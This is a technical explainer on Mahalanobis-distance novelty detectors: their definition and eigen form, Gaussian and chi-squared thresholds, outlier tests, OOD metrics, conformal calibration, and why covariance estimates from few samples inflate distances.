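# Mahalanobis distance detectors and covariance estimation with few samples

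## A distance that takes correlation into account

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from a set of data, using the spread of the data in each direction as the unit of length. Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis introduced it in *On the generalized distance in Statistics* (1936) to compare human populations. Scientists and engineers now also use it to detect novelty, treating a large distance between a new input and their existing data as a sign that the input is unlike those data. The calculation needs the mean of the data and their covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together. Most of the practical trouble comes from the covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from few samples.

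### What a range check misses

The simplest novelty detector needs no covariance matrix. It stores the smallest and largest value of each feature and flags any input that falls outside one of these ranges. It therefore misses unusual combinations of values that are each within range, as Mahalanobis's own data illustrate. In *Anthropological Observations on the Anglo-Indians of Calcutta*, Mahalanobis (1940) tabulated seven body measurements of 200 people of mixed European and Indian descent. Among the 145 adults, nasal length averaged 50.6 mm with a standard deviation of 4.4 mm, and upper facial length averaged 65.9 mm with a standard deviation of 5.2 mm.

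Suppose an invented record has a nasal length of 59.3 mm and an upper facial length of 55.5 mm. Each value lies two standard deviations from its mean, which is uncommon but not strange. The combination is impossible, because the nose is part of the upper face and cannot be longer than it. Checking each feature separately against its range would not flag the record.

Ecologists met the same problem in species distribution models, which predict where a species can live from climate and similar variables. Researchers often apply these models to regions or climates that the original data did not cover. Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014), in *Here be dragons*, pointed out that most methods for detecting this extrapolation checked each variable's range separately, and so missed new combinations of values within those ranges. A tool based on their work in the geographical software GRASS reports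 values outside a variable's range as "type 1" novelty and new combinations as "type 2".

How much the new combinations matter depends on the case. *Quo Vadis, Orthotrichum pulchellum?* projected the range of a moss across Europe. The researchers looked for both types with a Mahalanobis-based tool and judged the effect of new combinations negligible.

### The definition

Suppose the reference data consist of n samples, each a list of p numbers, one per feature. The mean μ is the list of the p feature averages. The covariance of two features is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if the two tend to be high or low together, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. The covariance of a feature with itself is its variance, the square of its standard deviation. The covariance matrix Σ is the p by p table of these covariances, with the variances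 on the diagonal. If every feature is first standardized to mean 0 and variance 1, the off-diagonal entries are the correlation coefficients.

The squared Mahalanobis distance of a point x from the data is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. In practice nobody knows μ and Σ, and an analyst puts the sample mean and the sample covariance matrix S in their place.

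With a single feature, the formula reduces to (x − μ)²/σ², the squared number of standard deviations between the point and the mean. McLachlan's *Mahalanobis Distance* illustrates this with two pairs of bell curves, each with means one unit apart. The distance between the curves is 1 when their variance is 1, and 2 when their variance is 1/4, since the narrower curves overlap less. With several features, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ replaces dividing by the variance. If the features are uncorrelated, D² is the sum of their squared standardized deviations. Correlation changes that sum, and the easiest way to see how is to remove the correlation first.

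### Whitening and the eigen form

Whitening is a linear transformation that turns correlated features into uncorrelated ones, each with variance 1. It replaces x − μ by z = W(x − μ), where W is a p by p matrix. As Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, show, W does this job if WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. The ordinary squared length of z is then

zᵀz = (x − μ)ᵀ WᵀW (x − μ) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) = D².

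So D² is the squared Euclidean distance from the centre after whitening. Whitening makes the data spread equally in all directions, so Euclidean distance works as expected.

Infinitely many matrices W satisfy the condition. Kessy and colleagues prove that they differ only by a rotation, and since rotation preserves lengths, they all give the same D². The most instructive choice is PCA whitening, named after principal component analysis. It first rotates the axes to line up with the eigen-directions of the covariance matrix, which are p perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated. The variance along eigen-direction i is the eigenvalue λᵢ. PCA whitening then divides the deviation along each direction by √λᵢ, the standard deviation in that direction.

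Write yᵢ for the deviation of the point from the mean along eigen-direction i. The squared length after whitening is then

D² = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + yₚ²/λₚ.

In this eigen form, each direction contributes its squared deviation divided by the usual variance along that direction. A deviation of 1 adds 0.01 to the total along a direction with variance 100, and 100 along a direction with variance 0.01. Small deviations therefore count heavily where the data barely vary, which is how the distance picks up broken relationships between features. For the same reason, the errors in small eigenvalues that come from having few samples can badly distort the distance.

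### A worked example

For two standardized features with a correlation of 0.9, the points (2, 2) and (2, −2) both lie two standard deviations from the mean on each feature, so a range check gives the same result for both. Their squared Euclidean distance from the centre is also the same, 2² + 2² = 8.

The covariance matrix has 1 in both diagonal places and 0.9 in the other two. Its determinant is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and its inverse has 1/0.19 on the diagonal and −0.9/0.19 off it. For a point (a, b) the definition becomes

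D² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²)/0.19.

For (2, 2) this gives (4 − 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 0.8/0.19, or about 4.2. For (2, −2) the middle term changes sign, and the result is (4 + 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 15.2/0.19 = 80.

The eigen form gives the same numbers and shows why they differ. The variance is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 along the diagonal where the two features are equal, and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 along the diagonal where one is the negative of the other. These diagonals are the two eigen-directions. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) both have a squared deviation of 8, but (2, 2) lies entirely on the first diagonal, so D² = 8/1.9 ≈ 4.2, while (2, −2) lies entirely on the second, so D² = 8/0.1 = 80. The distance D from the centre is therefore about 2 standard deviations for (2, 2) and almost 9 for (2, −2).

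For any correlation ρ between the two features, the same steps give 8/(1 + ρ) for the first point and 8/(1 − ρ) for the second:

| Correlation | D² of (2, 2) | D² of (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 0.63 | 4.9 | 22 |
| 0.9 | 4.2 | 80 |
| 0.99 | 4.0 | 800 |

The row for 0.63 uses the correlation Mahalanobis found between nasal length and upper facial length in the adults. In that row, the invented record of an impossible face, with one length two standard deviations above the mean and the other two below it, has a D² of about 22.

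As the correlation approaches 1, the middle column of the table approaches 4, which is the squared distance for one feature two standard deviations from its mean. When two features are almost copies of each other, a high value on both is hardly more surprising than a high value on one. The last column grows without limit. At a correlation of exactly 1, the variance along the opposite diagonal is zero, so the covariance matrix has no inverse and D² is undefined.

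### Units and recoding

The distance does not depend on the units of measurement. Converting one feature from millimetres to inches shrinks its deviations and its standard deviation by the same factor, so D² stays the same. Ordinary distance changes with the units, because it gives a feature more weight when it is measured in a smaller unit.

Like a change of units, replacing the features x with Ax + b, where A is any invertible matrix and b any fixed shift, leaves D² unchanged. The deviations become A(x − μ), the covariance matrix becomes AΣAᵀ, and the copies of A cancel against their inverses in the formula for D². *The statistical utilization of multiple measurements* (Fisher, 1938) noted this property for the distance between populations.

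In the worked example, the analyst could record the sum and difference of the two features instead of the features themselves. The sum has variance 3.8, the difference has variance 0.2, and the two are uncorrelated. The point (2, −2) now has a sum of 0 and a difference of 4, so D² = 16/0.2 = 80, as before. A range check on the new features would easily catch this point, because a difference of 4 is nearly nine standard deviations from the mean. The success of a range check therefore depends on which features are recorded. Linear recoding doesn't change D², although other recodings, such as taking logarithms, do.

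### From comparing populations to judging a single point

The measure first compared two groups because of the question that led to it. *C R Rao and Mahalanobis' distance* (Chaudhuri, 2020) recounts that the zoologist Nelson Annandale met Mahalanobis at a congress in 1920 and asked for help analysing measurements of Anglo-Indians in Calcutta. The measurements were of living people, though popular accounts often speak of skulls. Mahalanobis wanted to know which Indian castes and tribes the sample most resembled, and the standard tool for such questions was the English statistician Karl Pearson's "coefficient of racial likeness".

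Mahalanobis (1931), in an earlier part of *Anthropological Observations on the Anglo-Indians of Calcutta*, accepted Pearson's coefficient as a test of whether two samples differ, but not as a measure of how much they differ, because its value depended too strongly on the sample sizes. He dropped the size factor and called the new coefficient D². According to the blog essay *anthropometry and anglo indians* (2011), his first version added up standardized differences as if the features were independent, and the 1936 paper introduced correlation. Mahalanobis wrote in 1940 that the correlations "explicitly occur" in the generalized distance. As Fisher records, the early D² also included a division by the number of features p, which later authors dropped.

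For two populations with means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same covariance matrix Σ, the modern form is D² = (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂). Replacing one of the means with a single observation x gives the distance from a point to a population. Under the same assumption of a shared covariance matrix, the standard linear method assigns an observation to the population that is nearer in Mahalanobis distance. Chaudhuri illustrates this kind of problem with a case from the work of C. R. Rao, a younger colleague of Mahalanobis who wrote his doctoral thesis on such classification problems. In 1939 excavators recovered a skeleton from the ditch of an Iron Age camp on Highdown Hill in Sussex, and nobody could tell whether the man belonged to the Bronze Age population or to the Iron Age newcomers.

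Novelty detection uses reference data from only one population and tests whether a point lies too far from that data to belong to the same population.

### Fitting, scoring and judging a detector

To fit a detector of this kind, the user estimates the mean and covariance matrix from the reference data. The detector then computes D² for each new input and flags the input if D² exceeds a threshold. How to choose the threshold depends on what one assumes about the shape of the data, but it has to come from data other than the inputs under test. *Application of AI in Tablet Development*, a study that predicts the properties of pharmaceutical tablets, set every threshold on the data used to build the model before applying it to the test data.

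The monitoring system in *Self-Protected Virtual Sensor Network for Microcontroller Fault Detection* uses the Mahalanobis distance alongside a range check to decide how much to trust a neural network's predictions. The range check gives a yes or no, and the distance adds a graded value.

In machine learning, an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that does not come from the distribution of the reference data. An OOD input is "near" if it resembles the reference data in meaning and style, and "far" if it does not. For a reference set of dog photographs, a photograph of a wolf is near and a scan of a printed page is far. Two numbers summarize how well a score separates OOD inputs from normal ones.

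Suppose a tester scores 20 fresh normal inputs and 4 OOD inputs. Of the normal inputs, 18 get a D² below 5, one gets 7 and one gets 12. The OOD inputs get 6, 9, 30 and 80.

AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random normal one, counting a tie as half. There are 4 × 20 = 80 possible pairs. The OOD inputs that scored 80 and 30 rank above all 20 normal inputs, the one that scored 9 ranks above 19, and the one that scored 6 ranks above 18. The OOD input therefore ranks higher in 77 of the 80 pairs, an AUROC of 96%. A score with no information would get 50%. AUROC is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of normal inputs flagged as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the probability defined above.

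FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as normal when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the normal inputs. Here a threshold of 10 accepts 19 of the 20 normal inputs, which is 95%. It also accepts the OOD inputs with scores of 6 and 9, so FPR95 is 2 out of 4, or 50%. A lower FPR95 is better. FPR stands for "false positive rate", which can be confusing because "positive" here means "accepted as normal".

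The same detector looks excellent by AUROC, at 96%, but lets through half of the OOD inputs at the FPR95 threshold. AUROC averages over all thresholds, while FPR95 uses a single one, where two OOD inputs with modest scores are enough to produce a poor result. Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so D and D² give the same results. Both also require OOD inputs to test on, although the detector itself needs none, and a result obtained with printed pages is weak evidence of how well the detector would catch wolves.

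## What the Gaussian assumption is used for

D² can be computed for data with any distribution, but most users assume that the reference data follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to several features. (Statisticians also call it the normal distribution, but here "normal" means "not novel".) They use this assumption to justify treating points with larger D² as less likely, and to convert D² into a false-alarm rate, the share of normal inputs that a detector flags by mistake. The ranking by D² is also correct for many other distributions, but the false-alarm rate is much more sensitive to departures from the Gaussian.

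### Ranking points by density

The density of a Gaussian distribution at a point x is

f(x) = exp(−D²/2) / √((2π)ᵖ |Σ|),

where |Σ| is the determinant of the covariance matrix. Only D² depends on x, and the density falls as D² rises. Flagging the points with the largest D² is therefore the same as flagging the points with the lowest density.

The exponential function is not essential to this argument. Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, describe a wider family, the elliptically symmetric and unimodal distributions, whose density has the form

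f(x) = g(D²) / √|Σ|

for some strictly decreasing function g. Points of equal density lie on ellipsoids around the mean, and the density falls from each ellipsoid to the next one out. The family includes the multivariate t distribution, which produces extreme values more often than the Gaussian. For every member, D² ranks points exactly as the density does.

### From a distance to a false-alarm rate

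If the data are Gaussian and the user knows μ and Σ, whitening gives p independent Gaussian features with mean 0 and variance 1. D² is the sum of their squares, so it follows the chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom. A user who accepts false alarms on 2.5% of normal inputs sets the threshold at the 97.5th percentile of this distribution, which is 7.38 for p = 2 and 71.4 for p = 50.

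For two features, the probability that D² exceeds a value t is exp(−t/2). In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, about 12% of normal points lie farther out than (2, 2), whose D² is 4.2. For (2, −2), with a D² of 80, the share is about 4 in 10¹⁸. *On point estimation of the abnormality of a Mahalanobis index* applies this probability to medicine, where it is the share of a population whose test results are more unusual than a given patient's.

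A mistake in ecology changed the probabilities computed from Mahalanobis distances but not the ranking of locations. *Mahalanobis distances and ecological niche modelling* (Etherington, 2019) traces it to a 1993 paper on black bear habitat, which used a chi-squared distribution with p − 1 degrees of freedom instead of p, the number of features. Later papers and a popular software package repeated the error. Etherington simulated 200 sightings of an imaginary species with known preferences for temperature and rainfall. With p degrees of freedom, the estimated suitability of each location matched the true value almost perfectly, and with p − 1 it was too low. For example, with two features, the correct distribution gives a location with a D² of 3 a probability of 22%, and the wrong one gives 8%. Most of the published studies were not affected because they used only ranks or a threshold.

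Data that are elliptical but not Gaussian cause the same kind of problem. If two features follow a multivariate t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the user knows their covariance matrix exactly, the ranking is still right, but 4.5% of normal points exceed the cutoff of 7.38, instead of 2.5%. At 13.8, the cutoff for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% under the Gaussian, the true rate is 1.3%. The error is proportionally larger at stricter thresholds because they depend on the far tail, where the two distributions differ most. Even for Gaussian data, the chi-squared distribution is only an approximation when the user has to estimate μ and Σ, and it is a poor one when samples are few.

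### Testing every point in a data set

Statisticians long used D² mainly to look for outliers inside a single data set. The classical test comes from the American statistician Samuel Wilks in 1963, and Cerioli, Atkinson and Riani (2011), in *Some Perspectives on Multivariate Outlier Detection*, explain how it works. For each of the n points, Wilks deleted the point, computed the determinant of the remaining data's scatter matrix (the covariance matrix before division by the sample size), and divided it by the determinant for the full data. The determinant measures the squared volume of the data cloud. A ratio Rᵢ close to 1 means that point i adds little to the volume, and a small ratio means that it adds a lot. The ratio is tied to the point's distance by

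Dᵢ² = (1 − Rᵢ)(n − 1)²/n,

so the smallest ratio belongs to the point with the largest D². The test compares this largest D² with what a data set without outliers would produce. Each point has helped to determine the mean and covariance matrix that it is measured against, so the exact distribution of its D² is a rescaled beta distribution and not the chi-squared.

The largest of many distances needs a higher cutoff than a single distance. If each of 100 independent normal points has a 2.5% chance of exceeding a cutoff, at least one point exceeds it 92% of the time. Wilks corrected for this with the Bonferroni inequality, under which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each of n points has a false-alarm rate of α/n, the chance of any false alarm is at most α. Caroni-Richardson, in *Multivariate Statistical Outliers*, confirmed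 by simulation that these cutoffs are accurate when Wilks's statistic is used to test for one outlier, but not when it is used to test for two or more at once.

With two features and 100 points, the correction raises the chi-squared cutoff from 7.38 to 16.6. For the 145 adults in Mahalanobis's data, the corrected cutoff would be 17.3. The invented record of an impossible face, with a D² of about 22, would still exceed it.

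The correction makes real outliers harder to detect, and many analysts skip it. Cerioli and colleagues report that testing each point separately at 2.5% is perhaps the most popular choice, and warn that analysts who do this must expect to find "outliers" in most data sets of realistic size. In their example, the search for fraud in European Union trade data covers hundreds of transactions in each of thousands of markets, and uncorrected tests would overwhelm investigators with false signals. Some current software includes the correction. The outlier map in *Interactive and Robust PCA Graphics with FSDA in MATLAB* (2026) draws a chi-squared contour at a false-alarm rate of 1% divided by the number of units. In a data set of Italian places, Milan lies most clearly outside the contour.

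Correcting the cutoff does not help if several outliers have distorted the mean and covariance matrix so much that other points have the largest distances.

### The empty centre

Each squared whitened feature has mean 1 and variance 2, so for Gaussian data D² has mean p and standard deviation √(2p). The standard deviation grows more slowly than the mean, and in high dimension nearly all normal points have a D² close to p:

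| Features p | Mean of D² | Standard deviation | 2.5% of normal points lie below | 2.5% lie above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.05 | 7.38 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 20.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 10 | 32.4 | 71.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 44.7 | 914 | 1,090 |

With 1,000 features, 95% of normal points lie in a thin shell between 30.2 and 33.0 standard deviations from the mean, and very few lie closer to it.

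A point at the exact mean has a D² of 0 and counts as the most normal point possible. For p = 50, the density there is about 72 billion times the density at a D² of 50, yet only about one normal point in 6 billion has a D² below 10, because the region near the mean has so little volume. Halving the radius of a ball in 50 dimensions divides its volume by 2⁵⁰, and the higher density near the centre is not enough to compensate.

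*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggests that this geometry may explain a failure of neural networks that estimate the density of images. Networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned a higher density to photographs of house numbers than to their own training images, yet samples drawn from these networks never looked like house numbers. The paper proposes flagging inputs outside the "typical set", the region where the logarithm of the density is close to its average. For Gaussian data, this means flagging a point when ½|D² − p| exceeds some limit, so points with D² far below p are flagged as well as those with D² far above it.

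A two-sided test on the Mahalanobis distance is slightly less sensitive to distant points than the usual one-sided test, but it also catches inputs that are unusually close to the mean. With 50 features and 5% false alarms, it accepts values of D² from 32.4 to 71.4, while the one-sided test accepts everything up to 67.5. If a monitoring system fills in missing sensor readings with their means, D² is 0 when every sensor has failed, and only the two-sided test flags this.

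The evidence is mixed for more complicated distributions. The test of Nalisnick and colleagues caught many of the difficult image sets, but its success on the same pair of data sets varied drastically between types of network. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) points out that the typical set is hard to define beyond simple cases such as independent features, and that nobody had yet used it successfully to judge single inputs from general distributions.

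Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject this reasoning. In a long series of tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable single series is all heads, but the typical set contains only series with about 75% heads. Replacing one of those series with all-heads gives a set that is just as small and slightly more probable, so the typical set's small size and high probability cannot be the reason for calling all-heads an outlier. They argue that the networks estimate the density badly, because a house number would never turn up among true samples of animals and vehicles.

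They also prove that no test can beat chance against every kind of novelty. One of their examples takes two uncorrelated Gaussian features and flips the sign of the second whenever the two signs differ. The altered points fill only half of the plane, but each keeps its D², so both the one-sided and the two-sided test are no better than guessing.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, add that density and typicality both depend on how the data are recorded. Replacing each whitened Gaussian feature with its percentile, for example, loses no information but spreads the points evenly over a cube. The density is then the same everywhere, so neither a density test nor a typicality test can single out any point.

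These objections rule out a two-sided test as a universal principle, but it can still be a practical choice. It seems worth using where blank or averaged inputs are a likely fault, despite its small drawback.

### Three data sets that defeat the ranking

When the data are not elliptical and unimodal, D² can rank points wrongly even with a perfectly known mean and covariance matrix.

Suppose a single feature takes values from two equally common clusters centred at −3 and +3, each with variance 1. The overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 1 + 3² = 10. The midpoint between the clusters gets a D² of 0, and the cluster centres get 9/10 = 0.9. The detector therefore rates the midpoint as more normal than the centres, although the density there is 45 times lower. The chi-squared cutoff is also too high. For one feature, the cutoff intended to flag one normal point in 40 is 5.02, which a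 point exceeds only if it lies more than 7.1 from zero. About one normal point in 46,000 does so.

Analysts often record the time of day as two features, the sine and cosine of the hour hand's angle on a 24-hour clock, so that 23:59 and 00:01 are close together. If the reference times are spread evenly over the day, the points form a ring of radius 1. Each feature has variance ½, the two are uncorrelated, and every real time has a D² of 2. The centre (0, 0) does not correspond to any time, yet its D² is 0. A point at radius 1.9 is also impossible, but its D² of 7.2 is still under the cutoff of 7.38. The ring's distribution is elliptical, because its density depends only on D², but the density does not fall steadily from the centre outwards. A two-sided test around D² = 2 would work perfectly here.

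Two switches control a lamp that is on exactly when they are in the same position. Let x₁ and x₂ be the switch positions, each +1 or −1 at random, and let x₃ be +1 when the lamp is on and −1 when it is off. Then x₃ = x₁x₂. All three features have mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of x₁ and x₃ is the mean of x₁x₃ = x₁²x₂ = x₂, which is 0, and the other pairs also have covariance 0. The covariance matrix is therefore the identity, and D² = x₁² + x₂² + x₃².

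All eight combinations of +1 and −1 have a D² of 3. Only four occur in the data: (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). Any of the other four would mean that the lamp or the wiring is broken. Both groups have the same D², so no one-sided or two-sided threshold can separate them, and the AUROC is 50%.

The covariance matrix contains only averages of products of two features at a time. D² can therefore detect a broken linear relationship, even among many features, but not a combination that is new in any other way. In the staircase, each pair of features looks independent, and the rule appears only in all three together.

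### Mixtures and kernels

If the data form clusters, each cluster can have its own Gaussian. Lin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *MMDCP*, note that a single D² for data with several classes measures the distance from the centre of the whole mixture, as happened with the two clusters. *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) gives a remedy for a symbol-reading machine that sometimes meets an "alien object" belonging to none of its classes. The machine declares an outlier only if D² to every class centre reaches a cutoff, so a legitimate symbol raises a false alarm only if it is also far from its own class. If 0.5% of the symbols in each class exceed the cutoff for their own centre, the overall false-alarm rate is at most 0.5%.

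This rule works for two of the three examples. The midpoint between the clusters has a D² of 9 from either centre, well over the cutoff of 5.02. In the staircase, each of the four working states can be a cluster. A broken lamp differs from the nearest working state by 2 on one feature, so if small measurement errors give every feature a variance of 0.01 within a cluster, its D² is 2²/0.01 = 400. The ring has no clusters, so it would need many small Gaussians placed along it.

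With 50 features, each additional covariance matrix adds 1,275 separate entries to estimate, and each cluster supplies only part of the data. Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping only the variances within each class, but this also discards the correlations that made the impossible face detectable.

Kernel versions of the distance change the features instead. They compute D² on an enlarged list that includes products and powers of the original features, and a kernel function lets them do this without writing the list out. For the staircase, the list includes x₁x₂. If the lamp reading has an error variance of 0.01, x₃ and x₁x₂ are almost perfectly correlated, and a broken lamp has a D² of about 403, compared with an average of 4 for normal points. For the ring, the squares of the two features add up to 1 at every normal point but not at the centre.

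Adding the squares and products of the features also requires more data, since 50 features produce 1,275 new ones. Zhang and colleagues mention two related methods, the one-class support vector machine and support vector data description, which learn a boundary around the normal data without estimating a density. Another option is to compute D² on features from a trained neural network, in the hope that these are closer to Gaussian than the raw inputs.

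### Thresholds from held-out normal data

A user who doubts the Gaussian assumption can still control the false-alarm rate by setting the threshold from the ranks of real scores. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a method that works with any score. The user splits the normal data in two, estimates the mean and covariance matrix from one part, and computes D² for the m points in the other part, the calibration set. The conformal p-value of a new input is

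(1 + number of calibration points with a D² at least as large) / (m + 1),

and the detector flags the input if this is at most α. With 199 calibration points and α = 2.5%, it flags an input when no more than four calibration points have a D² as large.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that if the new input is not anomalous, its score and the calibration scores have the same joint distribution in any order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 200 ranks, so if there are no ties, it lands in the top five with probability 5/200 = 2.5%. This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the data's distribution. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) attributes the guarantee to the calibration procedure rather than the detector.

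Exchangeability fails when the order or location of the observations matters, for example when a sensor drifts and this week's normal readings differ from last month's. It also fails if the user calibrates on the same points used to estimate the mean and covariance matrix. Because the estimates were fitted to those points, their distances tend to be smaller than those of new normal points. Lin and colleagues' method has this flaw because it skips the split to save data. They acknowledge the flaw and prove only that the resulting error shrinks as the sample grows.

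The promised false-alarm rate is an average over all possible calibration sets. Bates and colleagues warn that a user with an "unlucky" set may have a higher rate on every future input. With a target of 2.5% and 199 calibration points, the actual rate varies between sets with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. With 1,999 points, the standard deviation is still 0.35 percentage points. They also construct stricter p-values that hold for a chosen share of users, say 90%, but tests using these p-values miss more outliers.

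Outliers in the calibration set shift the rate in the opposite direction, as they tend to make the method too conservative, according to *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025). If five of the 199 calibration points are extreme outliers, they have the five highest scores, and the detector flags a new input only if it scores higher than at least one of them.

When many inputs are tested against the same calibration set, their p-values are correlated. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's method, which combines the p-values into one verdict on a whole batch, then rejects normal batches too often. When both sets are large and there are three times as many test points as calibration points, a nominal 5% test rejects 20.5% of entirely normal batches. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of normal inputs among those flagged, remains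 valid on average. But with m calibration points, no conformal p-value can be smaller than 1/(m + 1), and *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) finds that this limit matters most when novelties are rare. To flag a single novelty among 10,000 inputs while limiting that expected share to 10%, the procedure needs a p-value no larger than 0.00001, which requires about 100,000 calibration points. The chi-squared distribution can give p-values that small with any amount of data, but using them requires trusting the Gaussian shape far into the tail.

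Calibration also doesn't change the order of the scores. In the staircase example, all 199 calibration points have a D² of 3, and so does a broken lamp. The lamp's p-value is therefore (1 + 199)/200 = 1, the least anomalous result possible.

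## What goes wrong when samples are few

A covariance matrix for the 2,048 features of a common image network has about 2.1 million separate entries. If the number of samples n is no larger than the number of features p, the sample covariance matrix S has no inverse, so the formula for D² cannot be used. If n is only a few times p, the formula can be used, but the distances it gives for new normal points are too large.

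### Why S needs more samples than features

The sample covariance matrix S is the sum of the products (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ over all n samples, divided by n − 1, where x̄ is the sample mean. Each product has rank 1, meaning that it describes variation along a single direction. The deviations from the sample mean add up to zero, so the last one follows from the others, and the rank of S is at most n − 1. For example, two points vary only along the line through them, and three points vary only within a plane. In every direction perpendicular to that line or plane, the sample variance is exactly zero, whatever the true variance is.

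The sample covariance matrix S has rank at most n − 1, so it has no inverse when the number of features p is n or more. For continuous measurements, the rank is exactly the smaller of p and n − 1 (Pires and Branco, 2019, *High dimensionality*). With 50 features, 51 samples are therefore enough to make S invertible, but far too few to make the inverse accurate.

### How the sample eigenvalues spread out

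Suppose the true covariance matrix is the identity, so the variance is 1 in every direction. Along a direction chosen before looking at the data, the sample variance is 1 on average. But the eigenvectors of the sample covariance matrix S depend on the data. The first is the direction in which this particular sample varies most and the last is the direction in which it varies least, so the largest eigenvalue is too large and the smallest is too small.

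Volodymyr Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out the size of this effect in 1967. If p and n both grow while their ratio γ = p/n stays fixed below 1, the eigenvalues of S fill the interval from (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)², even though the true eigenvalues are all 1.

| p/n | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | Average of 1/eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 1.73 | 1.11 |
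| 0.5 | 0.09 | 2.91 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.003 | 3.80 | 10 |

Even with 100 samples per feature, some estimated variances are off by about 20%. The eigenvalues still average 1, but D² divides by them, so the overestimates and underestimates do not cancel. A new normal point has a true variance of 1 along every eigen-direction of S, so a direction with sample eigenvalue λ adds 1/λ to its D² on average. At p/n = 0.5, the most overestimated direction adds 0.34 instead of 1, and the most underestimated adds almost 12. The average over all directions is 1/(1 − p/n) = 2, so new normal points have about twice the D² they should have.

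The same holds for any invertible true covariance matrix, because whitening turns it into the identity without changing D². In practice, some data also have true variances close to zero, which makes the problem worse. Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026), in *ReMaD*, give the example of a large pretrained image network applied to a new kind of image, which may leave many of the network's features almost unused. Inverting the tiny eigenvalues then magnifies whatever noise remains in those features.

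Setting the threshold on held-out normal data would correct the false-alarm rate, but the detector would still rank shifted inputs above normal ones less reliably than it would with the true covariance matrix. For large p and a small shift away from the normal data, estimating the covariance matrix multiplies the shift's effect on D² by 1/(1 − γ) and the standard deviation of D² among normal points by a larger factor, 1/(1 − γ)^(3/2). The gap between normal and shifted inputs, measured in standard deviations, is therefore multiplied by √(1 − γ). A detector that would reach an AUROC of 90% with the true covariance matrix reaches about 82% at p/n = 0.5 and 66% at p/n = 0.9.

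### Fitted points and new points follow different laws

For Gaussian data, the exact distribution of D² is known for any n and p that leave S invertible. It depends on whether the point was used to compute the estimates.

For a fitted point, D² is distributed as

((n − 1)²/n) × Beta(p/2, (n − p − 1)/2),

where the Beta distribution covers the interval from 0 to 1. For a new normal point, D² is distributed as

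(p(n² − 1)/(n(n − p))) × F(p, n − p),

where F is the distribution of the ratio of two independent variance estimates. As n grows with p fixed, both approach the chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom.

Hardin and Rocke (1999), in *The Distribution of Robust Distances*, explain why distances are distributed differently for fitted points and new points. The estimates adapt to the random fluctuations of the fitted points, which makes their distances smaller and less variable. For a new point, errors in the covariance estimate S make the distance more variable.

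With p = 50 and n = 100, the points used to fit the mean and covariance have an average D² of 49.5, close to the 50 that the chi-squared distribution predicts, but new normal points average about 104. The chi-squared cutoff of 71.4 is meant to flag 2.5% of normal points. It flags about 88% of new ones and fewer than one in 1,000 of the fitted ones, so an analyst who checks the cutoff on the fitted points would conclude that the detector almost never raises a false alarm.

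The table shows how slowly the problem fades for 50 features:

| Samples n | Mean D² of fitted points | Mean D² of new normal points | New normal points above 71.4 | Cutoff that flags 2.5% of new normal points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 49.2 | 375 | over 99.9% | 970 |
| 100 | 49.5 | 104 | 88% | 175 |
| 200 | 49.8 | 68 | 37% | 103 |
| 500 | 49.9 | 56 | 10% | 81 |
| 1,000 | 50.0 | 53 | 5% | 76 |

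With 20 samples per feature, the false-alarm rate is still twice what the user asked for.

The problem can occur even with few features if there are also few samples. Neuropsychologists often compare one patient's test scores with those of a small control group. With four tests and 24 controls, a chi-squared cutoff meant to flag 2.5% of healthy people would flag about 9%. In the simulations in *On point estimation of the abnormality of a Mahalanobis index*, chi-squared p-values made patients look more unusual than they were in most cases.

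Factories have long treated the two situations separately. *Chapter 7 Multivariate Control Charts*, from a textbook on quality control, describes a first phase in which engineers check the measurements that define normal production and a second in which they monitor new output. For individual measurements, the control limit comes from the Beta distribution in the first phase and the F distribution in the second.

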